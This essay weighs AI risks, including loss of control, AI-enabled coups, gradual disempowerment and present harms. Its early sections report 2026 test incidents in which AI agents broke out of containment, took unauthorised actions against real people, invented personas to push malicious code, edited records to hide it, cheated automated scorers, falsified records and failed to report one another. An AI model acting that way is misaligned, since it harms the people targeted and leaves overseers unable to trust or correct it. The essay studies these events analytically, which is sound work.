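Later in July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. This time AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not need to break out. In 10 runs they took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

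In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A person recognised the code as malicious and refused it. The activity began three days before AISI discovered it. AISI then stopped the tests within about an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI could not tell how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

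Errors in the instructions made some agents believe that they couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. These errors explain only part of the behaviour, because agents with correct instructions also exceeded those limits in some runs.

### Resistance, eagerness or poor containment?

Poor containment contributed to the July attack. OpenAI found that agents had used the same software library in May to exchange notes and, by the end of that month, to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity disabled the library. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, one day before the new message board appeared. Better isolation, or a quicker response to any of these warnings, might have prevented the attack.

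But poor containment doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out. Eagerness to complete the task is still a good explanation. An early account in Fortune (2026) suggested that the AI was just completing a task and didn't know it was hacking, but METR's later evidence that agents often knew they were exceeding their task makes ignorance a poor explanation. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", a name that suggests a wish granted in a way the person never wanted.

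OpenAI's training had encouraged this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, as did attempts to probe systems outside the task. The model had learned to earn rewards, including by methods its developers did not want. This is misalignment even though no agent set out to harm anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

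The evidence of resistance to human control is weaker. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained records that agents had successfully falsified, though all the cases it found were small tests. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and seldom discussed hiding from people. Some agreed to experiments likely to end their own runs because the results would help other agents, which an AI that valued its survival above everything else would not have done. Still, this isn't very reassuring, because the agents made these sacrifices for a group that was working against its overseers' wishes.

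The agent that edited its posts in AISI's test came closer to resisting correction, but the person who challenged it was a target and had no authority over the test. The evidence of resistance would be stronger if an agent carried on after its own overseers had clearly told it to stop, or acted to prevent them from shutting it down. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

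The most plausible explanation is therefore that the agents were over-eager and poorly contained. That still supports part of Carlsmith's argument. Agents that were only trying to pass a test sought credentials, internet access and control over the record of their own work, because these would help them pass. The incidents provide much less support for his claim that such behaviour could grow until humanity permanently lost power.

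### Can people still correct AI?

A sceptic can point out that people stopped every one of these agents. By 25 July OpenAI had halted all training and use of the main model involved. In early experiments, it also found that the instructions and software surrounding its public products could make attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer in the same test. On this view, the incidents show ordinary faults that engineers found and can fix.

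The reduction is impressive, but it may not be enough when companies run so many agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents misbehave, that is 1,000 agents, and a hundredfold reduction would still leave 10. That is far better if each acts alone, but a single agent started the main message board in July, and hundreds of others then joined it. Measuring how often one agent misbehaves can therefore underestimate what a group will do.

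Using AI to monitor AI may help, and it may soon be unavoidable. 정 reports that Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta who co-wrote the September paper, said human abilities alone were no longer enough to monitor AI agents. The July attack is a reason for caution, because about 1,200 agents saw or took part in unauthorised activity and apparently none reported it. A monitor with different instructions might do better. OpenAI tested an automatic reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

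### Does the argument extrapolate too far?

Nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control, and the Singapore Consensus judged in August that current systems were not capable enough to do so. The July agents had plenty of computing power and worked together for days, yet METR found that they never achieved their main aim, which was to find a general method for fooling the scorer. They misunderstood how OpenAI was scoring them, crashed some of their own runs and sometimes undid one another's work. Taking over the world would require them to understand and outmanoeuvre many organisations trying to stop them.

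Extrapolating from a failed attempt at cheating to human extinction is a long step, but anyone who expects AI to remain correctable is also extrapolating, from systems that are still weaker than people in important ways. AI capabilities are changing quickly, and AISI says that deception in pursuit of a goal was largely theoretical until recently. OpenAI calls the July attack an outlier that required a rare combination of events. That description is less convincing after AISI saw agents share resources and deceive people in a different test of another company's model.

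The incidents should therefore raise our estimate of the chance that capable AI will pursue unintended goals more than our estimate of the chance that it will defeat every attempt at correction. In Carlsmith's calculation, raising only the 65% for harmful power-seeking to 90% would increase the total from about 5% to 7%. A much larger increase would require new evidence about his other claims, especially about whether people could regain control after things started to go wrong.

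### Will weaker AI do great harm first?

The sceptics also object that criminals or governments could do enormous damage with an obedient AI before any AI can outwit humanity. The Hugging Face attack strengthens this objection. If hundreds of agents could break into a company in pursuit of a test score, attackers could direct similar groups at a hospital or a power network. OpenAI expects attackers to do this and calls it a credible near-term threat.

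People who rank loss of control first can accept all of this. People could strengthen their defences after a terrible attack that left most of humanity alive, but not after a permanent loss of control. Some work helps with both dangers. Secure test environments and close monitoring can stop an agent from attacking a company, whether a criminal instructed it to or faulty training gave it that goal. The two dangers differ most in what happens inside the model. A perfectly obedient AI would not threaten its user's control but could be very useful to a terrorist.

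People who would put misuse first need to argue both that it will probably cause a disaster sooner and that the work needed to prevent loss of control can wait. If the September paper is right that AI could do most months-long research projects within two years, little time is left for that work. If hardware shortages or hard research problems delay automation by a decade, there is more time to deal with attackers first, but only if some researchers use that time to learn how to keep more capable systems under control.

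## Do concentrated power and gradual dependence matter more?

An AI system that always obeyed its users could not escape human control by itself, but it would be ideal for someone who wanted to seize a country. It would also be ideal for replacing workers, and if companies and governments replaced enough people with such systems, most people could lose their influence without anyone seizing power.

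### How a few people could seize power

Nobody can take over a country alone, so a coup can fail if enough people refuse to help. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow gave up within three days, partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in an established democracy.

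They see several ways it could happen. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal, so that a military robot passes every security test and later helps its maker take power. Or a few executives or officials could have sole access to AI that is far better than people at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, and use it to gain power until a coup became possible.

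Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of refusing and exposing the plan. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is about one in 23,000. If AI cuts the number needed to 20, that chance rises to 82%. Real people don't decide independently, since many will back whichever side they expect to win, so human refusal protects less than the first figure suggests. Even so, refusals have stopped some coups.

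### Would anything stop them?

AI will probably replace officials before it replaces soldiers. A language model can already draft orders and search intercepted messages, but a coup also needs someone to arrest opponents and hold buildings. Until robots can do both reliably, plotters will need people who might refuse.

AI systems could refuse too. If a developer trained a model to reject illegal orders, every copy might reject them, which would be a stronger barrier than a divided army. But anyone able to retrain the model could remove all those refusals at once. The July attack on Hugging Face isn't encouraging either, since apparently none of the agents tried to alert a human. A government can also look for a more compliant supplier, as the US Defense Department did when Anthropic insisted on limits.

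A secret loyalty would be hard to find by testing, because only its maker would know what activates it. Testers could try a million prompts and miss the right one. If the AI helped to build its successor, it might pass the loyalty on. The best protection is for many people to examine how a developer trains its models, but automation could weaken that. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. With that much automation, people might soon see much of an AI company's work only if they go looking for it. People may still have reviewed the September code, though, and the figure is not evidence of a hidden loyalty.

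Sole access depends on how far ahead the leader is. Amodei describes leads of a few months, so a company that tried to seize power today would face rivals with similar models. But if AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at today's pace. Rival companies would then be a much weaker check unless they sped up early enough to shrink the gap.

They would be a weak check on a head of state in any case. A president already commands the armed forces and may be able to pressure every AI company in the country. Foreign governments might deter a new dictator from attacking them, but they have seldom prevented dictators from taking over at home.

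The plotters would also have to trust their AI. If it had goals of its own, it might keep the power it had won for them, and the plotters would already have removed the people best placed to stop it. Some attempted coups could therefore end in loss of control over the AI.

The claim that AI will replace people who could refuse orders is the most convincing part of the argument, because governments and companies have ordinary reasons to automate those jobs. The claim that a tiny group could then hold a large country is less convincing, at least until machines can police the streets. If a group could do it, its regime might be unusually durable, because a loyal AI would remove the need to worry about its own guards, as past dictators have had to.

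### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Its premise is that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly through deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. These systems also serve people because they can't run without human work.

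Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it mostly to earn money, and customers can buy it mostly because they earn money too. In the United States, pay for work has made up around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did the work, most people would no longer earn the wages that give companies a reason to care what they want.

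Something similar could happen to the state. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. It would have less reason to do so if its revenue came from AI profits instead, and AI might also give it more influence over what its citizens believe. In culture, AI could replace people as artists and even as companions. Companies that had grown rich from automation could use their money to influence politics and public opinion in favour of more of it.

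Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. Suppose two insurers sell the same policy for $100 and make a profit of $3 on each sale. If one starts paying people $5 a policy to review the AI's decisions, it must accept a loss, raise its price or stop the reviews. Neither company wants people to lose control of the economy, but customers who choose the cheaper policy will push both towards that outcome.

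Dependence also grows before AI can do the work. If students expect AI to do a job in ten years, fewer will study for it now, and employers will spend less on training. By the time people want to take the work back from AI, too few of them may know how to do it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people control a smaller share of the economy, though they may be richer than ever. For example, suppose people direct all of a $100 billion economy, which then grows to $3 trillion. If they now direct $300 billion and AI systems direct the rest, people are three times as rich but control a tenth of the economy. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction. That is a much stronger claim than that people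 will lose influence, and it requires every attempt at redistribution to fail.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative one builds from smaller harms that leave society less able to cope with the next shock. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises Kasirzadeh's main scenario, a "perfect storm" of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

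For example, years of AI fraud might leave people unwilling to believe messages from banks or officials. A cyberattack then stops card payments for a week. The government says that savings are safe, but few people believe it, and a repairable fault causes a panic. An investigator who looked only at the cyberattack would miss the main cause of the panic, which was the earlier loss of trust.

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, whereas the one Kulveit and colleagues describe could look like a boom right to the end. Better emergency planning would help much more with Kasirzadeh's scenario than with theirs.

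### Could people keep their influence?

Even if AI systems ran every company, shareholders would still own the profits and could replace a system they disliked. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well on capital or government payments. But they worry that owners would have little real say over decisions too fast and complex for them to follow, and that some AI systems might effectively own themselves.

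A more immediate problem is that many people own very little. If wages disappeared and ownership stayed as it is, shareholders would keep their influence and everyone else would depend on them or on the state. Humans would then keep power through ownership, but a smaller group of them would hold it.

Voting doesn't depend on having a job. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them. But pensioners have never had to defend their rights in a country that needed nobody's work. States that live on oil are the closest comparison, and several of them give citizens generous payments but few political rights. Norway remained a democracy after oil made it rich, but its democracy was well established before it found oil. Even oil states need human police and officials, so we can't tell from them what would happen if a state didn't need people's work at all.

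An aligned AI could warn people of the drift. It might notice that no one at a ministry could check its work any longer, and advise the ministry to train people who could. But most of these systems would each advise a single company or ministry. The careful insurer's AI could explain the whole problem accurately and still conclude that the company would go bankrupt if it alone kept its reviewers. This is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough. Warnings would do more good if AI also helped voters agree on a rule for every insurer.

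Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios underestimate how people would react. He says that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, organised resistance and changes in public opinion. People also act on what they expect. For example, customers who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing power to AI could therefore cause upheaval well before AI was able to take it.

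The criticism is fair, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that economic pressure would weaken the political and cultural means of resisting. That seems plausible after decades of automation, but much less so at the start, when most people still have jobs, savings and votes. According to Jedlička, resistance could also bring serious social conflict. A government facing unrest might then be tempted to replace unreliable officials with AI.

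The thesis is also hard to test. Chin classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and non-linear, involving many AI systems and no single defining event. If living standards rise, a believer can say that prosperity is hiding the loss of influence. The thesis needs predictions that could fail. One would be that as wages fall as a share of national income, governments respond less to people who have lost work, even where those people still vote. If that share fell for a decade and governments remained just as responsive, that would count against the thesis.

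### Does building superintelligence mean handing over power?

In late 2026 leading AI developers began to argue publicly about whether humanity should, or must, give up control to superintelligent AI. On 22 October Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he attributed this acceptance to a shared belief that such a future was inevitable, rather than good. When he published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball said that the views were his own.

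Anecdotal evidence gives his description some support. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who did not want AI to rule humanity permanently but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic staff thought humanity would, and often should, hand authority to such systems. Mills's sources were also anonymous, and several of the critics she quotes work for Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

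Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his argument that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", even if AI governed more efficiently. He distinguished governing people from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he accepted that society might need to slow some automation so workers have time to adapt. He also wanted governments, companies and individuals to share decisions about AI's autonomy.

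His distinction answers the charge that he wants AI to rule, but not Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people lose influence because AI takes over so many ordinary tasks. A parliament could keep all its legal powers and still have little choice if it no longer understood the economy, the tax system or the advice it received.

OpenAI raised a related problem on 30 November. It claimed that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This is possible because alignment concerns what an AI is trying to do, not whether people can check and change what it does. Similarly, a patient may have an honest, skilful surgeon and still be unable to judge the operation.

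An AI's reasoning could become far too long for people to follow. Mowshowitz reports that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, took Claude and a human mathematician 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Anthropic later cut it to 76,000 lines. People can trust such a proof without reading it all because a much simpler program can verify it, but no program can verify that a national budget is wise or a peace treaty is fair. If an AI gave equally long reasons for recommending one, ministers could reject the advice, but they would struggle to know when they should.

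OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can become, and developers could relax them as safeguards and human abilities improve. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes read OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes a little too far, because the company also wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. But the proposal would bind OpenAI only if someone else set the thresholds or judged the safeguards. A perplexity score also can't show whether people still understand what they are approving.

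Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks none of the companies has a workable plan. In his view, every proposal for building superintelligence either hands power to it, leads to something worse or soon fails, so the alternative is not to build it. He discusses Boaz Barak's proposal to use AI monitors to keep people in charge and misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world. The plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to impose one.

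Mowshowitz's conclusion is strongest for AI far beyond human understanding. With weaker systems, people can hand over a task and still be able to take it back. A city that lets AI run its water supply can employ engineers who practise running it by hand. The practice costs money every year and appears useless until the city needs it, so a city short of money will be tempted to stop.

### Why both risks complicate the ranking

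Putting all advanced AI under one tightly guarded project might prevent theft and end a race, but it would also give a few people sole access to the technology, which makes a coup easier. Suppose that with five developers the chance of catastrophe is 3% from misuse, 4% from loss of control and 1% from a coup, and that these outcomes can't occur together. With a single project, the chances are 1%, 3% and 5%. Centralisation then seems to cut the risk from 7% to 4% if coups are left out, but raises it from 8% to 9% if they are included. These numbers are invented, and a well-supervised project might raise the risk of a coup by much less than four points, but anyone who ranks the risks without considering coups will miss the increase.

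Trying to keep AI from taking power can also concentrate power among a few people. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that Ball's suggestions in a lecture included restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The student magazine objected that this would create a monopoly at everyone else's expense. Its reading of the lecture is hostile, but the objection applies to any plan that protects human control over AI by giving that control to fewer people.

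Spreading AI widely has the opposite weakness. OpenAI says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and rival developers would probably make it harder for one company to dominate. But rivalry also makes the careful insurer dismiss its reviewers. A common rule could protect the reviewers without creating a monopoly, though countries would still have to resist relaxing it to attract business.

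Success against misalignment complicates the ranking further, because usurpers and cost-cutting employers both want obedient AI. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment fails, and that failure leads to catastrophe half the time. If alignment succeeds, there is a 20% chance that people lose power through a coup or gradual dependence. The total risk is 29%, with 15 points from misalignment and 14 from the other two. Halving the chance that alignment fails removes 7.5 points from the misalignment risk but adds 3 to the others, because obedient AI becomes more likely. The work is still worth doing, but it lowers the total risk by only 4.5 points.

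Someone who expects alignment to be very hard can reasonably put loss of control first and worry about coups later. The more confident someone is that engineers will solve alignment, the more reason they have to put concentrated power and gradual dependence ahead of loss of control. Whether concentrated power or gradual dependence comes first depends largely on how fast AI improves. If a few months' lead becomes decisive, a coup is the nearer danger. Slower progress gives rivals time to catch up and gives everyone more time to become dependent, which makes gradual dependence the greater concern.

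## Should harms already happening come first?

People may take decades to lose their influence through gradual dependence on AI, but some AI systems have already done harm. The health software company Epic gave hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor trace the failure partly to the training data, which included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, by which point the doctor no longer needed the prediction.

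This failure illustrates why many people would put present harms first. The victims are identifiable, and researchers can count the missed cases. A hospital that fixes the tool can count again to see whether the fix worked, which nobody can do for a measure against human extinction.

In a Noema essay responding to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that the real risks for the foreseeable future are harms such as mass surveillance, biased models and economic disruption. They think the most important may be people using AI to manipulate other people.

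There is also a moral argument. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) observes that researchers who focus on present harms tend to give priority to people who are already disadvantaged, while those who focus on misalignment tend to want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations. Someone who gives priority to the disadvantaged might therefore help a benefit claimant whom an algorithm wrongly flags for fraud before protecting people who haven't been born.

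### How direct is the evidence?

A count of victims doesn't show how much harm AI adds. In *Death by AI*, the psychologist Paul Bloom discusses a Waymo robot taxi that killed a cat in San Francisco, and argues that people should ask how AI compares with the alternatives. Suppose an AI tool misses 30 of every 1,000 seriously ill patients, while nurses working without it miss 40. The 30 are real victims, but without the tool, nurses would miss 10 more.

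Fraud and misinformation need the same comparison. Criminals who use AI for a scam could often have carried it out without AI. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essays, lists a 2024 study of 78 election deepfakes under the title "Political Misinformation is not an AI Problem".

Job losses are easier to find in particular trades than in the whole economy. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reported substantial losses among copywriters and translators. A year later, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they cited US unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

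Sometimes researchers can't agree on what caused a harm. They still dispute how much harm social media algorithms have done, whereas investigators can often trace a car crash to a fault. The evidence is therefore much more direct when an AI system makes a decision about a particular person than when it might have changed what millions of people believe.

### Who gains from warnings of extinction?

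Forecasts of disaster may benefit the companies that make them. A 2023 editorial in Nature claimed that the image of an all-powerful AI "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes and criticises the editorial.

The charge returned after the incidents of summer 2026. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls the executives' warnings misdirection. He complains that Altman and Amodei describe an existential threat as though they were only witnesses to it and someone else should prevent it. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, identifies a more specific benefit to AI companies, an exemption from antitrust law. Amodei wants the exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown, but Khan sees this as letting them police themselves. She compares it to Meta, which began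 overseeing its own behaviour around 2018. Almost a decade later, she writes, jury trials revealed that Meta had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

These are good reasons to distrust self-regulation, but some of the warnings come from people who have left the companies. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces the alarm of autumn 2026 to Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Prospect objects that journalists treated insiders as authorities, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender lamenting "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. She has a point, since building a model doesn't make someone an expert on how societies respond to it.

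Companies may also gain when people dismiss distant dangers, because that weakens the case for limiting their most advanced models. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice-president at Google. Neither his job nor Amodei's proves their claims wrong.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Many critics go further and say that talk of extinction makes present harms worse by distracting people from them. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna titled their 2023 article "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru also criticised that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. According to Bristow and colleagues, the letter's critics thought it focused too much on speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

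Richards and colleagues explain how the distraction might work. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and money spent on one problem isn't available for another. Rules written for superintelligence may also fit present problems badly. For example, restricting the release of open models might make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. Richards and colleagues would still fund some research on extinction from AI, but would not rank that risk with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

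Richards and colleagues also expect plenty of warning. AI depends on people to mine metals, build chip factories and maintain power stations. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to keep people alive, and each step towards automating this work would give people a chance to intervene. This is a good argument against sudden extinction but a weaker one against loss of control, because an AI could rely on human workers without leaving humans in charge.

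Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

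The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points. The best evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came from the second study, where the perceived impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third study. There, people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

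*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, concludes from these results that the distraction claim is simply untrue. That goes too far, because reading five headlines is very different from being exposed to years of news coverage. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

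More importantly, legislative time spent on one risk can't be spent on another, even if people worry about both. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year on AI and moves four of them from fraud to extinction. Its members might worry about fraud as much as before, but they would spend less time on it. Hoes and Gilardi measured neither legislative time nor research funding, the resources that Richards and colleagues worry about.

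There is little other evidence on those resources. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical safety techniques. Extinction had therefore not come to dominate published safety research by then, though paper counts are weak evidence of how money or political influence was distributed. US state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024, the year after the extinction statement. Fear of extinction evidently did not stop them from proposing AI laws, but nobody knows what they would have done without it.

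Campaigners may even have reason to talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy groups, report that public concern about AI rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health. They say warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public action.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a different reason to put present harms first. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to transform society over decades, with people remaining in control.

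Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from people adopting them. A better model can appear suddenly, but a hospital still has to test it, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before using it. Electricity took nearly 40 years to raise measured productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working practices. Figures from August 2024, now two years old, show that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

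They also think that competition does not have to erode safety. Waymo was cautious with its self-driving cars and came to lead the industry, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and shut down. In social media, competition did erode safety, partly because harm is so hard to trace to a particular product. This suggests that the market rewards caution when people can see who caused the harm, but that does little to prevent a disaster that happens only once.

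Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They think a dangerous system should fail long before anyone gives it much power. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job.

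A speculative risk can still be large. Suppose there is a 5% chance that advanced AI is prone to catastrophic misalignment, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is 1%, even though there is a 95% chance that the true risk is zero. Developers may also have to build a dangerous AI system to discover that it is dangerous, whereas astronomers could watch the asteroid YR4 without making a collision more likely.

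Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses, surveillance and the erosion of democracy matter far more than the catastrophic risks. They recommend resilience, or improving society's ability to cope with unexpected developments. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely more on email filters and secure browsers than on the model's refusals.

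Not everyone who worries about present harms accepts this view. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejects the label itself. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, points out that the argument doesn't extend to laws against harms such as deepfakes. Someone could agree that superintelligence is far off and still want strict rules for existing AI.

### What its authors said in 2026

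Narayanan and Kapoor kept their main view through 2026 but put more emphasis on fast technical progress. In May they stressed that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. Safety then depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They also said publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones, so they wanted governments to use that time to strengthen defences.

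In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan included existential threats among "valid things to worry about" and welcomed research on them. He still expected AI's largest effects to take decades.

In November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence and treat alignment as only one of many protections.

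The July attack is awkward for their 2025 argument that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before anyone had trusted them with an important job. However, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, locked the agents out and recovered, which is what resilience is supposed to achieve.

### Why an unlikely disaster might still come first

A rare disaster can outweigh a common harm if it is large enough. Suppose a present harm kills 10,000 people a year, or 100,000 over a decade. A one in 80,000 chance of human extinction during that decade has the same expected death toll. Price, a philosopher, calls this principle "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights,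 as a rough upper limit for risks to the whole species.

Richards and colleagues liken this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment, however unlikely, outweighs everything else. But the calculation above uses no infinities, and Price notes that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A better objection is that nobody can measure these probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that the estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, and a forecaster who can't tell one in 80,000 from one in eight million can't say which risk is larger. Price answers that people often have to act on rough estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. The uncertainty is a reason to doubt both confident dismissal and confident alarm, but it doesn't show how much money to spend.

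Waiting for direct evidence can also mean waiting too long. Engineers warned of faulty seals six months before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA could investigate and redesign the shuttle afterwards, but human extinction would leave nobody to make such corrections. Resilience also helps only if people survive and can still act.

Some measures help with both kinds of harm. Khan wants compulsory testing of advanced systems, independent supervision and enforcement of existing liability law. These could deter a company from releasing a harmful chatbot or running a dangerous experiment. Restrictions on open-weight models are harder to agree on because they might keep a dangerous capability from terrorists while leaving everyone else more dependent on a few large companies.

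## Which policies follow from each ranking, and where do they conflict?

Many AI policies, such as limits on open-weight models, reduce one danger but increase another. The sharpest conflict is over speed. Someone who fears what a rival would do with advanced AI, and trusts their own side, has a reason to race, while someone who mainly fears loss of control has a reason to slow everyone down, including their own side.

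A well-meaning head of an AI company can end up in favour of racing if they believe that a competitor or a foreign government would use very powerful AI to dominate other people. The obvious way to prevent that is to build it first, so the company would improve its models as fast as it could and release only enough to pay for the next ones. For anyone worried about misalignment, this is close to the worst possible plan, because it leaves little time to find faults and lets few outsiders look for them.

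Whether to race depends heavily on how hard AI is to control. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance of tyranny if it builds superintelligence first and a 40% chance if its rival does. By hurrying, it can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, which cuts the risk of tyranny from 22.5% to 15.5%. Racing looks worthwhile if hurrying also raises the chance of losing control of the AI from 2% to 4%, but makes things worse if it raises that chance from 10% to 20%. Two advisers who consider tyranny and loss of control equally bad could therefore recommend opposite policies because they disagree about how hard AI is to control.

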